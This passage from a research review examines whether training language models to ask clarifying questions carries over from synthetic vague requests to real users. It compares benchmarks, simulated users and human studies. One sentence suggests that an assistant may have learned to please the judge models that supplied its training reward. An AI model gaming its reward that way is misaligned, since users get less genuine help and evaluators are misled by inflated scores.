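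Neither Berant and colleagues nor the CIGAsk researchers varied the share of complete requests within a dataset. Comparing CIGAsk's three datasets can't isolate the effect of that share, because they also differ in content, and the paper reports separate ask rates for ambiguous and clear questions only for PACIFIC. A direct test would train the same model on equally large sets with 16%, 50% and 79% incomplete requests, all drawn from the same matched tasks, and compare the ask rates for complete and incomplete requests on one test set. Repeating the 50% run with the penalty multiplied by 5.25 would show whether a builder can use a higher penalty instead of a larger share of complete requests.

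## Whether the training carries over to naturally vague requests

Training requests are vague because a builder left something out on purpose. An office manager who types "Write an announcement about the office move" has her own reasons for being brief, and a model that asked good questions in training might still not ask her any. Researchers have checked for this with four kinds of test, which differ in what is new to the model:

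| Test | What is new |
|---|---|
| New tasks of the same construction | The subject of the request |
| Other datasets | The subject and the reason the request is vague |
| Other simulated users | The way the user answers |
| Real people with their own requests | All of these |

Most of the published evidence comes from the first kind of test, which is also the easiest to pass.

### New tasks of the same construction

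VagueBench's test queries cover subjects the model hasn't seen, but the same procedure makes them vague and the same simulated user answers the model's questions as in training. The table shows ask rates and coverage scores for queries with only the goal blurred and for the vaguest queries.

| Model | Ask rate, goal blurred | Ask rate, vaguest | Coverage, goal blurred | Coverage, vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
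| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained with the GRPO variant | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the GRPO variant | 76.6% | 82.0% | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Llama learned to ask questions almost as often as Qwen, but on the vaguest queries it recovered only 0.43 hidden pieces of information per turn, about half of Qwen's 0.87. Teaching a model to ask seems easier than teaching it to choose a good question. Zhang and colleagues say these gains are probably an upper bound, because real users give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

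Pranav M R and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 290 of their image descriptions and tested them on 78 others. One version was trained with simulated users who answered every question, and the other with simulated users who could lose patience. The table shows the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description when a patient user answered one question per hidden detail, and when the model could ask nothing.

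| | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| With questions | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Without questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Training added about 50 points when the model could ask questions and almost nothing when it couldn't, so the model hadn't simply become better at guessing. Most of the gain remained when the simulated user stopped answering early, with the two trained versions recovering 69.1% and 65.9%. But their questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, so they took more work for the user even when the number of questions was the same.

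When the researchers let the models decide how much to ask, the trained versions stopped too early. With a patient user, the version trained with impatient users asked 4.78 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Recovery of the hidden details fell by 7.2 to 13.3 points, depending on the version and the user. The loss was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, which suggests that the models asked too few questions but that their questions were about as good as before.

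High recovery can also come from a simulated user who gives too much away, so the researchers audited 667 of its answers to the version trained with patient users. The model had asked about all but 1% of the details in those answers. But 31% of the answers revealed at least two hidden details, when the user was supposed to give one at a time. For 81% of the details, the question had named only a topic, such as the background, and the simulated user chose which property to describe, where a person might choose a different one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both played the user and did the audit, so it may have missed some recurring problems in its own answers.

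### Other datasets

Zhang and colleagues then tested their trained models on two datasets they hadn't used in training, AmbigQA and MultiWOZ 2.4. MultiWOZ contains conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services, in which the assistant has to learn the user's requirements and complete the task. The MultiWOZ users in this test were simulated.

| Model | Ask rate on ambiguous AmbigQA questions | MultiWOZ tasks completed |
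|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 1.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained | 34.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 5.1% | 39.9% |

These results support two readings. One is that the training transferred. VagueBench mostly teaches a model to ask for missing information, whereas AmbigQA's questions have competing interpretations. Both models still asked questions far more often on AmbigQA after training, and Qwen also completed twice as many MultiWOZ tasks.

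The other reading is that most of the effect disappeared. A model that asked clarifying questions on roughly 90% of VagueBench's vague queries did so on only 16% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. The drop matters because AmbigQA's questions are closer to natural vagueness than anything in VagueBench. Real people typed them into a search engine without trying to be ambiguous.

The right ask rate on AmbigQA isn't 100%, though. Some of its readings are far-fetched, and a short answer can often cover two or three of them. A low ask rate might therefore reflect good judgement, so it helps to look at which questions the models chose to ask about. The paper gives each model's F1 score for deciding when to ask, and the share of its questions that concerned ambiguous requests follows from that score, *F*, and the ask rate on ambiguous requests, *R*:

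$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F}$$

An *F* of 0.263 for Qwen gives a *P* of about 68%, and an *F* of 0.447 for Gemma gives about 64%. Roughly half of AmbigQA's questions are ambiguous, so the models did only moderately better than picking questions at random. If the test set has the same mix, Qwen asked for clarification on about 8% of the clear questions and Gemma on about 20%. Gemma's higher ask rate therefore probably comes partly from asking more often whether or not a question is ambiguous.

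The MultiWOZ results show that the ask rate alone is a poor measure of transfer. Gemma asked for clarification on about twice as many ambiguous AmbigQA questions as Qwen, but its MultiWOZ score rose by 2.7 points, while Qwen's rose by 13.3. Completing a booking also depends on how well the model uses what it learns from the user, and GPT-5.4, which had none of this training, did better than both trained models.

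Zhang and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained with simulated users to help with documents, code and maths. It asked questions in response to only 3.2% to 4.4% of VagueBench's vague queries. Practice with simulated users in one kind of work evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ask questions in another.

### Other simulated users

A model can also adapt too closely to the simulated user it trained with. Suh and colleagues tested this by training the same small assistant with different simulated users and then swapping the users. The "role-player" below is an ordinary language model told to act as a user. The "imitators" are models fine-tuned on real users' messages, and the second learned from conversations from a different period. Judge models scored the assistant's responses from 0 to 100.

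| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the first imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| First imitator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second imitator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with its usual partner and 12 with each imitator, so more than half the improvement carried over to the imitators. In the study with people, however, it did no better than the untrained assistant. Passing a test with a second simulated user is therefore weak evidence that people will notice a benefit. The assistant may partly have learned to please the judges, since its training reward was the same kind of score.

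Opening the role-player's training conversations with real users' first messages raised the resulting assistant's score with the first imitator from 72.9 to 78.2. This simple change closed just over half the gap to the assistant trained with the imitator. Training rewarded response quality rather than asking questions, but the result still supports using real opening messages as visible requests.

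Another comparison suggests that language models playing users say too much. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users based on ordinary language models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These six also mentioned more about their circumstances and praised the chatbot more often. A user like this supplies details that the model would otherwise have to ask for. UserLM, a simulated user trained on real messages, was closer to people in most respects but wrote only 90 words. It had an advantage because it had been trained on one of the sources of the test conversations.

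*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found that more capable models weren't consistently more like people. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports that assistants perform worse when the simulated user was trained on real messages, so scores obtained with a role-playing model are probably too high.

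### A test with people

Pranav M R and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, a preregistered study whose plan they published in advance. They relaxed one rule in the plan, lowering the minimum session length from 30 to 25 minutes, which affected three participants. The results cover 76 people and 456 rounds.

In each round, a participant saw a photo and wrote a request for an image that matched it as closely as possible. The model then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point. An image generator drew the picture once, from the model's final description. Everyone did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the version trained with patient users, in random order.

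The researchers scored each round by how much closer the result came to the target between the first request and the end of the conversation. They measured closeness with the same kind of similarity score as IntentRL's reward.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
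| Gain in similarity of the description to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photo | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got results closer to the target after answering fewer questions. The difference between the models was clearest when participants answered three to five questions. It wasn't significant when they answered one or none, which again suggests that the improvement came from the conversation.

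The improvement was much smaller with people than in simulation. After adjusting for the number of questions and the choice of photo, the trained model's lead was 0.034 for descriptions and 0.014 for images, compared with 0.157 and 0.050 with a patient simulated user. Some of this drop was to be expected, because people answered fewer questions and chose for themselves what to put in their first request. The study also didn't ask participants how satisfied they were with the images, so it is hard to tell whether users would notice the gains.

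Participants saved time only because they stopped earlier. Each answer added about 46 seconds to a round, and when participants answered the same number of questions, rounds with the two models took about equally long. Participants may have stopped because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, or because the longer questions tired them.

The researchers also suggest, on evidence they call weak, that the trained model asked fewer but more precise questions. The published examples are at least as consistent with broader questions. The untrained model asked questions such as "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one asked "What specific elements should be included in the scene composition". Participants answered the first kind with a few words and the second with whole sentences. The trained model seems to have learned to name a part of the picture and let the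 user describe it, which fits the audit of the simulated user.

### Why copying a photo is easier

This strategy works well when the user can look up the answer. A participant who was asked about the foreground could look at the photo and describe it, but an office manager who is asked what her announcement should include has nothing to look at, and may have wanted help deciding that. Because the target was fixed and complete, the study couldn't test how the model deals with someone who is undecided or changes their mind. Pranav M R and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for tests in which preferences are uncertain or still developing.

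The study also didn't test whether the model can identify when a question is needed. The model asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped it, and its instructions said that the request might be missing details. The result therefore shows that training on artificial gaps can improve the questions a model asks people, but not that the model would have asked any on its own.

Participants chose their own words and what to leave out, so this is a better test than a simulation. Even though they could see the photo, they left out enough detail for good questions to help.

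### Why people leave things out

A builder's program removes details by chance or by importance. People leave them out for at least three reasons, which call for different questions:

| Reason | Office-move example | What a useful question does |
|---|---|---|
| It seems obvious | Everyone in the office speaks French | Asks for the fact |
| They haven't decided | The announcement could mention parking or leave it for later | Sets out the options |
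| They don't know it matters | Staff have to return their old key cards before the move | Explains why the answer matters |

Removing details from complete tasks produces gaps that resemble only the first kind. In the image study, when a question wasn't covered by the simulated user's description, the user replied that they had no preference, and the model received no reward for asking. A model trained this way could even learn to avoid asking about the subjects on which a real user most needs help.

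Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that VagueBench, which fixes the preferences in advance, can't measure this either.

### How people word vague requests

Real and synthetic requests also look different. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared 1,000 queries from users of the Danish national encyclopedia's question-answering system with three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote those queries as keywords for the second set and as conversational questions for the third.

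| | Real users | First synthetic set | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| With a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

The keyword set's average query length is almost the same as that of the real queries, but its lengths vary less. It has hardly any single-word or long queries, whereas real users wrote both. Checking only the average length of a training set's visible requests would miss this difference.

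Such differences can lead to wrong conclusions about a system. Hussain and Nielbo tested a search method in which a language model drafts a possible answer and the system searches for articles that resemble it. Compared with ordinary search, this raised the share of queries that found any article by 32.9 percentage points with the synthetic keywords, but by only 14.2 points with real queries. The paper's headline comparison (over 90% of synthetic queries needing a language model's help, against 27.8% of real ones) exaggerates the gap. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing, and the same measure for the synthetic keywords would be roughly 40%. Synthetic requests could similarly mislead a builder about how often clarifying questions are needed, though an encyclopedia search is a much simpler task than most requests to an assistant.

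Having people write the requests doesn't fully solve the problem. Before Airbnb had a natural-language search, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE*, gave people travel scenarios and asked what they would type. The team later compared these answers with live searches:

| Length | Survey | Live searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 words | 15.6% | 34.9% |
| 9 words or more | 27.6% | 10.0% |

People seem to write more complete requests when they know someone will read them. This probably also happened in the image study, which promised a bonus for a close match, so participants' requests may have been much less vague than those they would normally type.

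A language model polished VagueBench's vague queries, so training on them may expose a model to few of the sentence fragments and misspellings that people type, even if the queries leave out plenty of information.

### Other tests with people

Few other studies test trained models with people, and none has participants bring their own tasks. UserRL, an earlier project, had only five participants in its preliminary study, according to Pranav M R and colleagues. Suh and colleagues' study was much larger, but participants picked a writing task from a list and answered questions about it, such as who the audience was, before typing a request. They had therefore already thought about details they might otherwise have left out.

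In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students compared clarifying questions from a trained coding assistant with those from a model that had only been given an example. GPT-4o-mini wrote the vague requests using the same prompt template as for the training data, so in this respect the test was no harder than one on new tasks built the same way. The students also rated the questions without having to answer them.

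No published study seems to have compared a model trained on hidden intents with its original version in a deployed assistant.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with people who already have something to do, such as an email to write or a trip to plan. Each participant would type a first message as usual, without knowing that the study is about missing information. Before seeing a reply, they would privately note what they want and mark anything they haven't decided, much as ThoughtTrace's participants recorded their reasons. Some participants would make these notes only at the end, to check whether writing them earlier changes how people answer.

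The researchers would then run the trained model three times for each task:

| Who writes the request | Who answers | What a worse result than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A language model, from the notes | A simulated user with the notes | – |
| The participant | A simulated user with the notes | The model relies on synthetic wording |
| The participant | The participant | The model relies on simulated answers |

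The participant should have the real conversation before seeing the others, because a question in one of those could remind them of a detail they had forgotten.

The comparison also needs four models: the original, the original with an instruction to ask when something is unclear, one trained on synthetic requests, and one trained on real first messages with details recovered from later turns. If the instruction works as well as the training, there is little reason to train. Only the instructed model should be given any hint that details may be missing, and all four must be free to answer without asking a question first.

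To find out which requests needed a question, the researchers could have the original model answer each one several times without asking anything. If its answers usually satisfy the participant's notes, the request was complete enough, and any question about it counts as needless. For the other requests, they would measure how often each model asks, how many of the wishes in the notes the result meets, and how much time and typing the user has to put in. Points the participant hadn't decided need a separate score, such as whether the participant was glad to have been asked.

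Participants should also choose between results without knowing which model produced them. If people prefer the trained model 58% of the time, as they did with Suh and colleagues' better assistant, detecting that preference reliably takes about 300 independent comparisons. Satisfaction shouldn't be the only measure, since people might trust an assistant more just because it asked them a question. *Is That Clear?* (2026) is a useful precedent. It gave 90 people an assistant that asked clarifying questions and another 90 one that didn't, and planted mistakes in the answers without telling participants to look for them.

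The participants should be varied too, because people in different offices may disagree about what is too obvious to mention. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to test whether simulated users can stand in for them, and grouped the American participants by age and dialect.

Zhang and colleagues could take an easier first step by running their trained models on the 5,000 real queries they analysed at the start of their study, which their published transfer tests don't include. This would show whether the ask rate stays around 90% when nobody has rewritten the requests.
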